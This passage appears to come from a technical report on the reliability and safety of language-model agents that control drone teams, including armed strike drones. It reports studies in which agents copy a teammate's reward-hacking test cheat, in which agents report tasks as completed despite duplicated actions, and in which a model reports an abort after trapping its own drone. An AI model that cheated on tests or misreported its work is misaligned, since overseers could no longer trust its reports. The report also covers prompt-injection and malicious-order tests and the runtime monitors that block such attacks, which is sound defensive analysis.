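A drone team has the same kind of gap if one agent searches, another identifies the target and a third plans the approach, but none checks the clinic's 200-metre limit. An agent responsible for that limit could close the gap, but it would also become a central point of failure. Letting this agent stop a strike is safer than letting its approval replace other checks. The result may not fully apply to drone teams, since Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and no vehicles.

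### Copying a teammate's shortcut

Agents can pick up behaviour as well as false facts from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and told them not to cheat. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

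Rejecting cheats did not stop cheating from spreading between agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could read the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. When the networks moved to a second problem, no agent cheated.

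This is good evidence that behaviour passes between agents, but the cheat differed from an ordinary mistake because it showed the other agents how to pass a test that no honest answer could pass. A drone gains nothing by repeating a false sighting. A closer parallel would be an agent that marks a strip of ground as searched without flying over it. If the command software accepts the entry, other agents may learn that they can finish this way too. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

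The rejected cheats also suggest that marking a false entry "rejected" does not correct the record, because the entry is still there to copy.

### When redundancy beats correlated error

Dividing work among several agents can also limit the damage from compounding errors. Suppose a survey takes 120 steps, each step is 99% reliable, and all of an agent's work after its first error is wasted. One agent would correctly complete 58% of the survey on average. Three agents with 40 steps each would complete 82%, because one agent's error does not spoil the others' work. The chance of a perfect survey is 30% either way. The advantage of a team disappears if the agents pass their errors to one another, so agents that divide up an area should share only the information they need.

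Several drones can also check the same vehicle. Suppose each of three drones mistakes another vehicle for the target 10% of the time, and the team accepts the majority's answer. If the drones' errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If half of each drone's errors come from a cause that misleads all three, such as a wrong description of the truck, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time.

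That is still better than one such drone, but worse than one drone with a better camera and a 5% error rate. The three cheaper drones are together more accurate than the better one only if shared causes account for less than about 39% of their errors.

Using different language models may not bring the share that low. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At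 least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote has no way to identify which model is right.

Shared errors can also inflate test scores. COLA's evaluation used a second language model to help judge whether the agents had decided correctly. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tends to overrate less accurate models, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

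As with checks on a single plan, new evidence should help more than extra models given the same evidence. For example, a thermal camera can reveal a painted decoy that looks real in images from three ordinary cameras.

The team also has to choose how much agreement to require. If each of three drones correctly judges whether an object is the target 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote finds the real target 97% of the time. Requiring all three to agree cuts false identifications from 2.8% to 0.1%, but the team misses the real target 27% of the time. For a search that a drone can repeat, a majority is probably enough. Before a strike, it is usually better to risk missing the target than to risk hitting the wrong one.

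## Errors that can be undone and errors that cannot

A drone team can search again if it misses its target, but it cannot undo a strike on the wrong vehicle. Most actions on a mission fall between these extremes.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of office-software agents into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that nobody can undo. It sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. By this standard, almost no flight command is reversible, because even a drone that returns to its old position has less charge than before. For a vehicle, it is more useful to ask what a correction requires and what it cannot restore.

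| Class | Example | What a correction takes | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading the battery level | Nothing | Nothing |
| Recoverable | Flying to a wrong waypoint | Flying back | Time and battery |
| Partly recoverable | Revealing the drone's position, or flying out of radio range | Moving away, or regaining the link | Secrecy, and any chance missed in the meantime |
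| Final | A crash or a weapon release | No correction exists | The vehicle, or whatever it hit |

Corrections can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file, they erased changes that someone else had made since the agent's edit. An operator who restores an earlier version of a fleet's plan could likewise erase a no-strike limit that the commander added after that version was saved.

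The classes are not easy to assign, even for office tools. One of the two authors reviewed the draft classes for 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI suggested, and agreed with only 75. The reviewer rated 67 of the other 73 tools as harder to reverse than the draft did.

### The same action at a different moment

Suppose a drone takes a wrong turn at a point from which home is $h$ minutes away, and it has $B$ minutes of flight left. If it flies the wrong way for $d$ minutes and then retraces its path, it can still get home if

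$$2d + h \le B$$

If an agent mistakenly turns an aircraft directly away from home when home is five minutes away, the battery determines how long the mistake can still be undone. With 20 minutes of flight left, the agent has seven and a half minutes to notice and turn back, but with eight minutes left it has only 90 seconds. A headwind on the way back would leave even less time.

DroneServer, the command server from the square survey, handles some commands differently depending on the situation. It treats switching off the motors as more critical in the air than on the ground and requires an extra confirmation for it. If telemetry is missing or out of date, it still accepts commands to land, hold or return, but refuses takeoffs and new movements.

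These rules don't cover every action that can prevent a drone from returning home. In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's 2026 simulations, GLM-4.7-Flash had to fly to the nearest hospital and return. It reached the hospital, then uploaded its own geofence around the destination and switched it on. Every later command to return the drone home failed, and the model reported that it had aborted the mission.

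Each action here could be undone. DroneServer can clear a geofence, although doing so in flight requires the extra confirmation. But a real drone would have used up battery while the model worked out what was wrong, and might have had to land at the hospital. The new fence would have passed a check that it was valid and contained the drone. A better check would also test whether the drone could still get home. This single run shows how an agent can trap itself, but not how often that happens.

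*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar check for customer-service agents. Before an action that changes something, the software looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it from the current state. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is too low. Task scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of work, and stronger models often did worse. On airline tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's average score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the blocks may have had benefits not reflected in the scores. A rule that blocks whatever is hard to reverse can't be used unchanged on a strike mission, because it would block every weapon release.

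### Two final steps in a mission of 100

The earlier arithmetic can be extended to separate ordinary steps from irreversible ones. Suppose each of $n$ steps goes wrong with probability $e$, the agent or operator repairs a share $r$ of the errors in ordinary steps, and $m$ steps are irreversible. The chance of success is

$$\bigl(1-e(1-r)\bigr)^{n-m}\,(1-e)^m$$

If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of error, two steps are irreversible, and the agent repairs 70% of errors on the others, the mission succeeds 73% of the time. With no irreversible steps it would succeed 74% of the time, so those two steps hardly affect the success rate. They matter more as repair improves. If the agent repaired 95% of ordinary errors, the success rate would rise to 93%, and about two of every seven failures would come from the irreversible steps. With perfect repair, the success rate would still be only 98%, because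 errors on the irreversible steps cannot be undone.

The formula treats a release as correct if the release step itself goes right. But a drone can release its weapon exactly as ordered at a truck it misidentified twenty steps earlier. Suppose ten of the ordinary steps determine the target, such as reading the order, recording the truck's description and matching it to an image. At the same rates, there is a 3% chance that at least one of them contains an unrepaired error. With the 1% risk in the release step, about 4% of releases are wrong, four times the rate from the release step alone. The formula does count these missions as failures, but it doesn't distinguish them from a survey that missed a corner.

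Assuming a fixed repair rate also overstates how many errors are corrected shortly before the release. Suppose that every later step has a 20% chance of revealing an earlier error. The agent then catches 89% of errors made ten steps before the release, but only 36% of those made two steps before it. Identifying the target is often one of the last steps, so few steps remain to reveal a mistake in it.

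### Doing the same thing twice

An agent can also make an irreversible mistake by repeating a correct action. Suppose it orders a drone to drop a package and the reply never arrives. If the drone never received the order, the agent should send it again, but if only the reply was lost, the drone may drop a second package when the order is repeated. Some commands, such as "fly to this coordinate", are safe to repeat, but sending "fly 60 metres east" twice takes the drone 60 metres too far.

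*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem in simulated office software. Despite its name, the benchmark mostly tests recovery from faults, not the undoing of actions. The researchers ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault in which the software carried out an action but its reply was lost. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Of the tasks they completed normally, they completed only 46.7% with the fault. With a harness that simply repeated the request after an error, 53% of the faulted runs contained a duplicate action.

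The newer models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 did no better with that harness, recovering about 21% of the time. The harness contributed to the failures by resending requests automatically. On four tasks, Sah and colleagues also varied when the fault occurred and tried checking the outcome before resending.

| When the fault occurred | Recovered by resending | Recovered by checking first |
|---|---|---|
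| Before the action took effect | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the action | 0% | 26% |
| After the action, before the reply | 43% | 75% |

Interrupted actions were the hardest to recover from because neither resending nor skipping them gave the right result. A fleet that has received half of a new plan poses a similar problem.

Stronger models can handle a lost reply if they have a reliable way to check what happened. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 25,930 simulated runs. The six strongest duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs where the reply was lost, but in 56% of runs where the original request was still on its way. In the second case, they typically checked, found that nothing had happened, and sent the request again before the first one arrived. A radio link that delays messages could cause the same error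 on a drone.

Operators may not learn about duplicates from the agent, which reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had them. Agents were also no more careful with irreversible actions. After an unclear result, they repeated an irreversible action without checking 9.6% of the time and a reversible one 6.3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found more caution in deciding whether to act at all, since agents acted more readily when someone could undo the action. But this caution was unreliable. In one test, Qwen3.5-27B sometimes made an irreversible cancellation even though a second item also matched the request. In 63% of those runs, it mentioned the other item in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through.

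The best remedy in Li's tests was to give every request an identifier, so that the receiving software carries it out at most once. When every action accepted an identifier, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Software aboard a drone could apply the same rule to a release order and reject a second copy even without a working link, but it would still carry out a wrong order the first time it arrived.

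Restarts make repeated actions harder to detect. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a harness can restore an agent's text to a saved point but can only partly restore the outside world. The restored agent may have no record that it already released a package. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that agents write different tool calls after a restore, so software that looks for an identical request misses the repetition. Its remedy is to have a second model compare the meaning of the calls before an irreversible one goes ahead. A simpler remedy for a drone would be to keep the record of releases on board, outside the agent's text, and count the remaining packages.

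There is little research on this kind of recovery. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026) provide a way to roll back an agent. Wang and colleagues found no error that damaged an outside system in the 95 failed runs they traced, so their estimate of how often restoring the agent would help does not cover irreversible effects.

### Safeguards before the final act

The simplest safeguard is to wait. If each check has a 20% chance of revealing an earlier error, adding five checks before a release would raise the chance of catching an error made two steps before the end from 36% to 79%. This works only if the extra checks bring new evidence.

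The table compares waiting with other safeguards. No published test compares them on armed drones, so the entries are based mostly on reasoning about how each safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Cost in speed | If an enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay before release | The full delay, every time | It still runs, but no operator can use it to intervene |
| Loiter point, where the drone circles until it may proceed | A detour and a wait, both of which use battery | The drone can wait only until it needs its remaining charge to get home |
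| Abort window after release, for a weapon that can still divert | None, unless someone aborts | The abort order doesn't arrive |
| Fresh confirmation of the target by onboard sensors | Usually seconds | It still works, but without outside evidence |
| Human approval just before release | Seconds to minutes | No approval arrives, so the drone follows a default rule |

The drone should confirm the target again after waiting for approval, because a truck moving at 5 metres a second travels 300 metres in a one-minute wait, and another vehicle may take its place in the camera's view. Loitering uses up the time available for correcting other errors. In the low-battery example, the drone had three minutes to spare, and a two-minute loiter would leave one.

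Waiting before checking is a better safeguard against duplicate actions when there is a limit on how late messages can arrive. In Li's tests, a two-minute wait led to exactly one action in 99% of runs when the original request took 90 seconds to arrive. When the request could take up to two hours, even a one-hour wait led to exactly one action in only 84% of runs. An expiry time on each release order would set such a limit, because the drone would ignore an order that arrived too late.

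Having the model that gave an order confirm it adds little protection. For its most dangerous commands, DroneServer returns a description of the consequences and a single-use code, and the model has to send the command again with the code. When Ramos Silva and Burke gave models a malicious order to cut the motors, Grok 4.20 did so in all ten simulated trials without reasoning, but refused every time with reasoning. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the second confirmation should come through a channel that the model can't write to, but they have not yet built one.

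Telling an agent that its actions will be checked can make it less careful. When Li's software told GPT-6 Sol that it would verify actions before repeating them, the model asked the human operator for help in 3% of the runs with late requests, down from 12%. Duplicates in those runs rose from 50% to 71%, because neither the software nor the model could detect a request that was still on its way.

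Human approval is more useful if the operator doesn't have to give it constantly. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary office sessions through their software and found that it would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per session. At that rate, requests from a dozen drones could easily become routine. Asking only before final actions would give the operator more time to examine each one, but the operator would then have to catch every earlier mistake about the target.

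Because jamming can cut off communication, designers have to decide what a vehicle should do when it hears nothing from its controller. In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's simulations, the program controlling a survey disappeared for four minutes, and the drone finished its plan anyway. That is a sensible default for a survey, but the same rule would let a strike go ahead without approval.

Suppose that 4% of proposed strikes are wrong, an operator catches 90% of the wrong strikes they review, and jamming blocks 20% of requests for review. If the drone strikes when it gets no answer, 1.1% of missions end in a wrong strike. If it holds fire, the figure is 0.3%, but one mission in five ends without a decision. An enemy who knows that the drones hold fire when jammed has good reason to jam them more often.

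## Verified controllers placed between the model and the vehicle

A rule that makes a drone hold fire when nobody answers is dependable only if software other than the language model enforces it. Runtime assurance extends enforcement by separate software to the whole flight. Because engineers can't prove the model safe, they prove properties of a much smaller program between the model and the motors. Some engineers hope that, with this program in place, the way the model's errors compound will no longer matter.

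### An untrusted controller and a trusted one

*Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a presentation on US Air Force research, traces the approach to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and 2000s. Simplex has four parts: a complex controller that performs well but may fail, a simple, verified fallback controller, a monitor, and a rule for switching between the two controllers. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a system with the safety of the fallback and the features of the complex controller.

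Sorting a list shows why this can work. Suppose a program sorts a list with a fast but unproven method, then runs a simple check that the result is in order and has lost nothing. If the check fails, the program sorts the original list with a slow method that has been proved correct. The final list is always right, however bad the fast method is.

A vehicle can't discard a bad state and start again, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback while recovery is still possible. A drone flying at 15 metres a second that can brake at 3 metres per second squared needs 37.5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the drone's position 20 times a second, the drone can fly up to 0.75 metres before the monitor reacts. If a language model took three seconds to make the same check, the drone would fly 45 metres in that time, which is one reason to use simple code for the monitor.

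Later designs relaxed some of the original requirements. The Air Force programme allowed several fallbacks for different emergencies. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of CPS* (2021) allows even the fallback to be unverified, because the software checks the fallback's planned commands before relying on them. In one of its simulations, F-16s collided when neural networks controlled them directly, but with the checks in place they passed each other safely in a pattern like a roundabout.

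### A fence in one dimension

Instead of switching controllers, a filter can adjust each command just enough to keep the vehicle safe. Engineers often do this with a control barrier, a function $h(x)$ that measures how much safety margin remains when the vehicle is in state $x$. The safe set contains every state where $h(x) \ge 0$. A vehicle that starts in the safe set never leaves it if the filter always enforces

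$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -a\,h(x)$$

where $a$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

Suppose a fence lies 100 metres north of the launch point, and a drone is $x$ metres north and flying towards the fence at speed $v$. The margin is $h = 100 - x$, and it shrinks at rate $v$, so the condition becomes

$$v \le a\,(100 - x)$$

With $a = 0.2$ per second, the drone may fly at up to 10 metres a second when it is 50 metres from the fence and up to 2 metres a second when it is 10 metres away, and its permitted speed at the fence is zero. If the model commands 15 metres a second at the 50-metre point, the filter reduces the speed to 10. After ten seconds of flying at the maximum permitted speed, the drone would still be about 7 metres from the fence.

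The constant $a$ has to suit how hard the drone can brake. At 15 metres per second, the limit takes effect 75 metres from the fence and requires the drone to brake at 3 metres per second squared. With $a = 1$, it would take effect only 15 metres from the fence and require braking five times as hard. A drone that could brake at only 3 metres per second squared would need 37.5 metres to stop, so it would cross the fence. The proof also holds only if the drone's measured position is accurate. If the position could be wrong by 5 metres, engineers would have to move the fence 5 metres inwards.

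### Filtering a model that steers in words

A barrier needs a direction and a speed, but a language model might choose only an action such as "evade left". *SAGE-LLM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) converts each action into a cone of possible directions. The cone might extend 10 degrees to either side of the intended direction for precise tracking, or 60 degrees for an emergency manoeuvre. The filter finds the direction in the cone that would bring the drone closest to an obstacle, and treats the action as safe only if that direction would still leave enough distance.

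In simulated chases around five obstacles, a drone using SAGE-LLM caught its target in 90% of episodes and was in a safe state for 99.73% of time steps. But in 8% of episodes it hit an obstacle or came dangerously close to one. This may be because, when the filter detects danger, SAGE-LLM hands control to another language-model controller rather than to a verified fallback like the one in Simplex.

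In a test with obstacles in random positions, Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system, including one that retrieves written knowledge about tactics and flying.

| Filter | Retrieved knowledge | Targets caught | Episodes without danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80% | 85% |
| Yes | No | 55% | 90% |
| No | Yes | 70% | 45% |
| No | No | 50% | 60% |

With the filter alone, the drone caught only 55% of targets, which the paper attributes to the filter making it too cautious. But the drone caught even fewer with neither part, and adding the filter raised the success rate in both comparisons, so the model more likely lacked the knowledge to catch the target. Every percentage for whole episodes is a multiple of five, which suggests that each row covers only about 20 episodes, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

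### Rules about the order of actions

Some dangers depend on what happened earlier, not on where the vehicle is. Engineers can express rules about them in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". For example, the order "do not enter the valley before a scout reports it clear" becomes

$$\neg\,\text{enter valley} \;\; \mathbf{U} \;\; \text{valley clear}$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until".

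*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) used such rules to constrain robot agents running on GPT-4. A language model translates a plain-language prohibition into a formula, and a person who knows the logic verifies the formula. Software then turns it into an automaton, a map of the permitted states and the moves between them. The Safety Chip checks each action before the agent takes it. If the action would break a rule, the software blocks it and adds an explanation to the agent's prompt.

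In one household example, the agent had to reach the toilet, but the rules required it to enter the bedroom before the living room and the living room before the bathroom. It first proposed going straight to the bathroom, and its second proposal was to go straight to the living room. After both proposals were refused with reasons, it planned the whole route in the right order. Yang and colleagues report that their system strictly obeyed its constraints in a simulated home and on a real robot.

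The automaton stores the rule outside the context window, so context compaction cannot erase it. But the method assumes the software always has the correct facts. If a scout's agent misreads an image and reports that the valley is clear, the automaton will let the next drone enter.

### Checking a plan before it starts

Writing and verifying a formula for every place would take too long in unfamiliar surroundings. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system that automates this step. The designer writes general rules, such as not harming people. A separate language model, which never receives the user's messages, applies the rules to the robot's current map and writes formulas about specific places. Conventional software then checks the robot's plan against the formulas and replaces the plan if it breaks any of them.

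Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a ground robot that planned with GPT-4o, using prompts designed to make the planner produce harmful plans. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5%. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, but they do not prove that the formulas capture what the designer meant.

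SafeGate, described in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), instead begins by checking the command. A language model lists possible hazards from the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. The software matches these hazards to human-written templates, then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or ask for more information.

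An authorised command comes with a "contract" that states what must remain true throughout the task, what must be true before particular actions, and what must stop the robot. Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, checks the plan against this contract, and a monitor checks again as the robot moves. If the monitor halts the robot, the planner cannot override the halt.

In a test of 230 commands, SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones. RoboGuard authorised 74.7% of the safe commands and 39% of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o with a single prompt also authorised none of the unsafe commands, but only 51.8% of the safe ones.

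RoboGuard did much worse here than in its own test. Obi and colleagues attribute many of its failures in another simulation to dangers that no written rule covered, such as missing information about a person or an object. They also wrote both SafeGate's templates and its benchmark, which may have favoured SafeGate. No mistakes in 100 unsafe commands is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.7%, by the statistical interval used earlier.

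A check can also miss a danger because the plan is too brief. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that contains only "go to the hall". A monitor accepts it because the hall is safe, but the navigation software then takes the robot through a forbidden construction area. GARV also checks the places the robot may pass through during each action. In a controlled test, it exposed all 12 hidden hazards that the researchers had planted.

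In another test, a forbidden area lay on the shortest route, and GARV found a safe detour in 72 of 90 cases. In the other 18, no safe route existed within the permitted length. GARV's guarantee holds only if the map is accurate and the navigation software follows the approved route. A drone's monitor would similarly need the flight path as well as the destination.

### A bound on harm learned from logs

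The methods so far depend on rules or hazards that someone has described. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, October 2026) describes a filter that uses logs to limit the probability of irreversible harm. Engineers still choose a few yes-or-no facts about the situation, such as whether the agent has permission to delete files, and define which states count as harm. The logs then show how often each action led from one state to another.

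The software adds a safety margin to these estimates in case the logs are misleading. It then assumes that an agent always picks the most dangerous permitted action, and works backwards from the end of the task to calculate the highest possible risk. If that risk is above a chosen limit, the software forbids actions one by one until the risk is within the limit. The result applies to any agent behind the filter, so an operator can replace the language model without repeating the calculation.

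The size of the margin shows how much data this needs. For an action with two possible outcomes, the method allows the true probability to differ from the logged share by up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2R/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of logged attempts, $R$ is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the logs mislead the calculation. With 50 such pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, an action that caused no harm in 10,000 attempts could still have a 2% risk. Reducing this to 0.1% would take about 3.8 million attempts. Engineers could get that many from a simulator, but the bound would then describe the simulator.

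The guarantee also depends on assumptions that a vehicle could break.

| Assumption | How a drone could break it |
|---|---|
| The chosen facts and the action determine the probabilities of what happens next | The wind changes the result but is not among the facts |
| The software can recognise harm, and harm is final | No recorded fact shows that the drone hit the wrong truck |
| The agent can always stop safely | A hovering drone eventually runs out of battery |
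| The environment responds in the same way to every agent | An enemy learns one model's habits |
| Engineers have listed every possible outcome of each action | Jamming produces an outcome that nobody listed |

Baheri and Wei tested the filter on simulated file operations, with a scripted agent and small Qwen2.5 models. Some of the files contained hidden instructions to delete data and send it out. None of the 1,050 episodes run with the filter ended in harm. Without it, the share that did ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the agent.

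The filter's effect on task completion varied by model. One 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because, after the filter blocked its action, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. A 1.5-billion-parameter model always began with a forbidden action, halted safely, and never finished the task. Baheri and Wei did not test vehicles, so their results are good evidence for the method in software but not yet for its use on a drone.

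### 110 orders to leave the permitted zone

The best evidence from drones concerns a much simpler filter, DroneServer's geofence. In 2026 Ramos Silva and Burke ordered eleven models to fly a simulated drone to a point 50 kilometres north, far outside the permitted zone. They repeated the order five times per model on each of two autopilots, for 110 trials. The models declined in 48 trials and the geofence blocked the other 62, so no drone left the zone.

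The safety checks took 0.12 milliseconds per call, less than a thousandth of the typical wait for a tool call to return, so the delay is no reason to leave them out.

In the trials, models could not get past the fence by persuasion or by mistake, but every trial used the same distant target. The trials therefore provide little evidence about harder cases, such as a target just outside the boundary or a safe destination with an unsafe route. In one flight of a real drone, however, the server refused a target only 30 metres outside the fence, and the drone held its position and later landed normally.

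DroneServer checks commands before they reach the autopilot, which protects the vehicle less than a barrier that continuously corrects its movement. If wind pushes the drone towards the fence, there may be no new command for DroneServer to reject. The autopilot can have its own fence, but Ramos Silva and Burke warn that someone may have switched it off without the server reporting an error.

The safety software can also contain mistakes. Altitude can mean height above sea level or above the launch point, and some software measures it downwards. While Ramos Silva and Burke were developing DroneServer, confusion between these conventions five times turned "20 metres above home" into an order to fly underground. They fixed the problem by putting the conversion in one shared piece of code. Engineers can trust a fallback only if they have checked such details, which is easier when the program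 is simple.

### Safe, but unfinished or wrong

A filter can stop some errors from causing damage without helping the mission succeed. Suppose a model proposes a forbidden action on 1% of steps, and the filter blocks every one. If each block ends the mission, only 37% of 100-step missions finish. If the model finds a permitted alternative after nine out of ten blocks, 90% finish. Both sets of missions are equally safe, and their completion rates differ only because of how often the model recovers from a block.

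Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional Simplex design, the fallback controller stays in control after a switch. A drone might then fly home safely after one bad command, even though the model could have completed the survey. Returning control to the model lets it try again, but it may repeat the mistake. For example, the drone could keep approaching a fence and turning back, which is safe only until its battery runs low.

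The model should also receive an explanation when the filter changes a command. If the filter stops the drone at a fence without telling the model, the model may record that the drone reached its destination and plan the next step from that false entry. The Safety Chip's explanations and DroneServer's refusals reduce this risk.

Other errors never trigger the filter, and these compound as they would without it. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and the filter detects 60% of those errors. Even if the agent recovers perfectly from every block, undetected errors occur on 0.4% of steps, so only 67% of 100-step missions avoid them.

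Attacking the wrong truck is the clearest example. The drone can stay inside the geofence, below its height limit and clear of every obstacle, and still strike a truck that has nothing to do with the mission. A geofence can't catch every wrong target the way the check in the sorting example could catch every wrong answer.

### The case for relying on a filter

Supporters of runtime assurance argue that language models should not control fast movements. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, propose using the model as a slow supervisor that adjusts goals and limits, while a fast, certified controller keeps the vehicle stable. Engineers could then treat the model's delay like a slow network, a failed request like a lost message, and a false output like a physical disturbance, such as a gust of wind. If the disturbance is small enough, the controller can keep the resulting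 deviation small.

This approach works well for errors in speed or position, although Du and Chan acknowledge that the field still widely lacks formal proofs of stability. It works less well for errors of identity. If the right and wrong trucks are parked 10 metres apart, choosing the wrong one moves the target by only 10 metres. A controller could treat that as a small disturbance, but the harm would be the same as if the trucks were a kilometre apart.

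Filters can enforce some rules that depend on what an object is. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a filter that accepts spoken rules, such as keeping a certain distance from cars. A language model identifies the kind of object and the limit, a camera system finds the objects, and the filter adjusts the robot's path around them. A similar filter could keep a drone away from a clinic, but the camera system would still have to recognise the clinic. The paper also gives no formal guarantee that the robot will remain safe over time.

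Supporters can also say that a filter is worth using even if it doesn't solve every problem. If it reliably prevents collisions and keeps the vehicle inside the permitted area, operators can give more attention to the target. This argument is strong for a mapping drone, since most of the serious harm it could do is physical and measurable. It is weaker for an armed drone, which can do its worst damage while obeying every movement limit.

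Engineers can narrow that gap by drawing a second, much smaller fence for weapon release. If a person has identified a parked truck, a 20-metre fence around it would exclude most other vehicles. The fence would also block a strike if the truck drove away, and a person would have to identify the truck again before moving the fence. Letting the model move the fence would avoid that delay, but the model could then move it to the wrong truck.

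## From test scores to mission reliability when every run differs

Engineers can prove that a filter will keep a drone inside its fence, but not that the language model behind the filter will survey the right field or find the right truck, so they have to fly the mission many times and count the successes. That count is hard to interpret because the same order can produce a different flight each time.

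### Why identical orders produce different runs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one of those tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token. At 1, a common default, it picks each token with the probability the model assigned.

Even a little randomness at each step adds up. Suppose that at every step of the twelve-step square survey, a model takes its usual action 95% of the time and one alternative, such as checking its position again, the other 5%. Two runs will match on any one step 90.5% of the time, but on all twelve steps only 30% of the time. One flight is therefore a much poorer guide to the next flight than one answer to a single question is to the next answer.

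Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all the variation. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost tied, a change in the last digit can change which one the model picks.

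Timing also makes runs differ. Suppose that in one run the agent reads an altitude of 19.8 metres after takeoff and sends the drone north. In another, it takes the reading half a second earlier, gets 19.1 metres, and checks again. The second run then has an extra call and reply in its context window, and its drone starts the first leg later and meets a different gust. From then on, the agent makes every decision with different text in its context and the drone in a slightly different place than in the first run.

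Providers also change their models. A name such as ChatGPT-4o-latest refers to whichever version is current, and providers eventually withdraw old models, so a test result may describe a system that nobody can run any more. A military can avoid this by keeping its own copy of a model and freezing the harness and serving software, but it then misses later improvements.

### How much the runs differ

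Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in a calendar (*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, 2026). The temperature was 1, and the simulated tools always returned the same reply to the same request, so any differences between runs came from the models.

Yagubyan scored how similar the order of tool calls was between runs. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the calls that would have to be added, removed or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, divided that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. If one square survey used twelve calls and another was the same except that it skipped one arrival check, they would score 0.92. A separate score measured how closely the details of the calls matched, such as names and dates.

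| Model | Similarity of call order | Match in call details | Different call orders in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

The models mostly called the same tools in the same order but filled in the details differently. These differences did no measurable harm in the tasks tested, because a search for "alice" finds the same person as a search for "Alice". But the details of a drone's calls are coordinates and altitudes, so this result probably doesn't carry over to drones. The match in details was 0.72 for clear requests and only 0.52 for deliberately ambiguous ones, which is a bad sign for orders that state only a desired effect.

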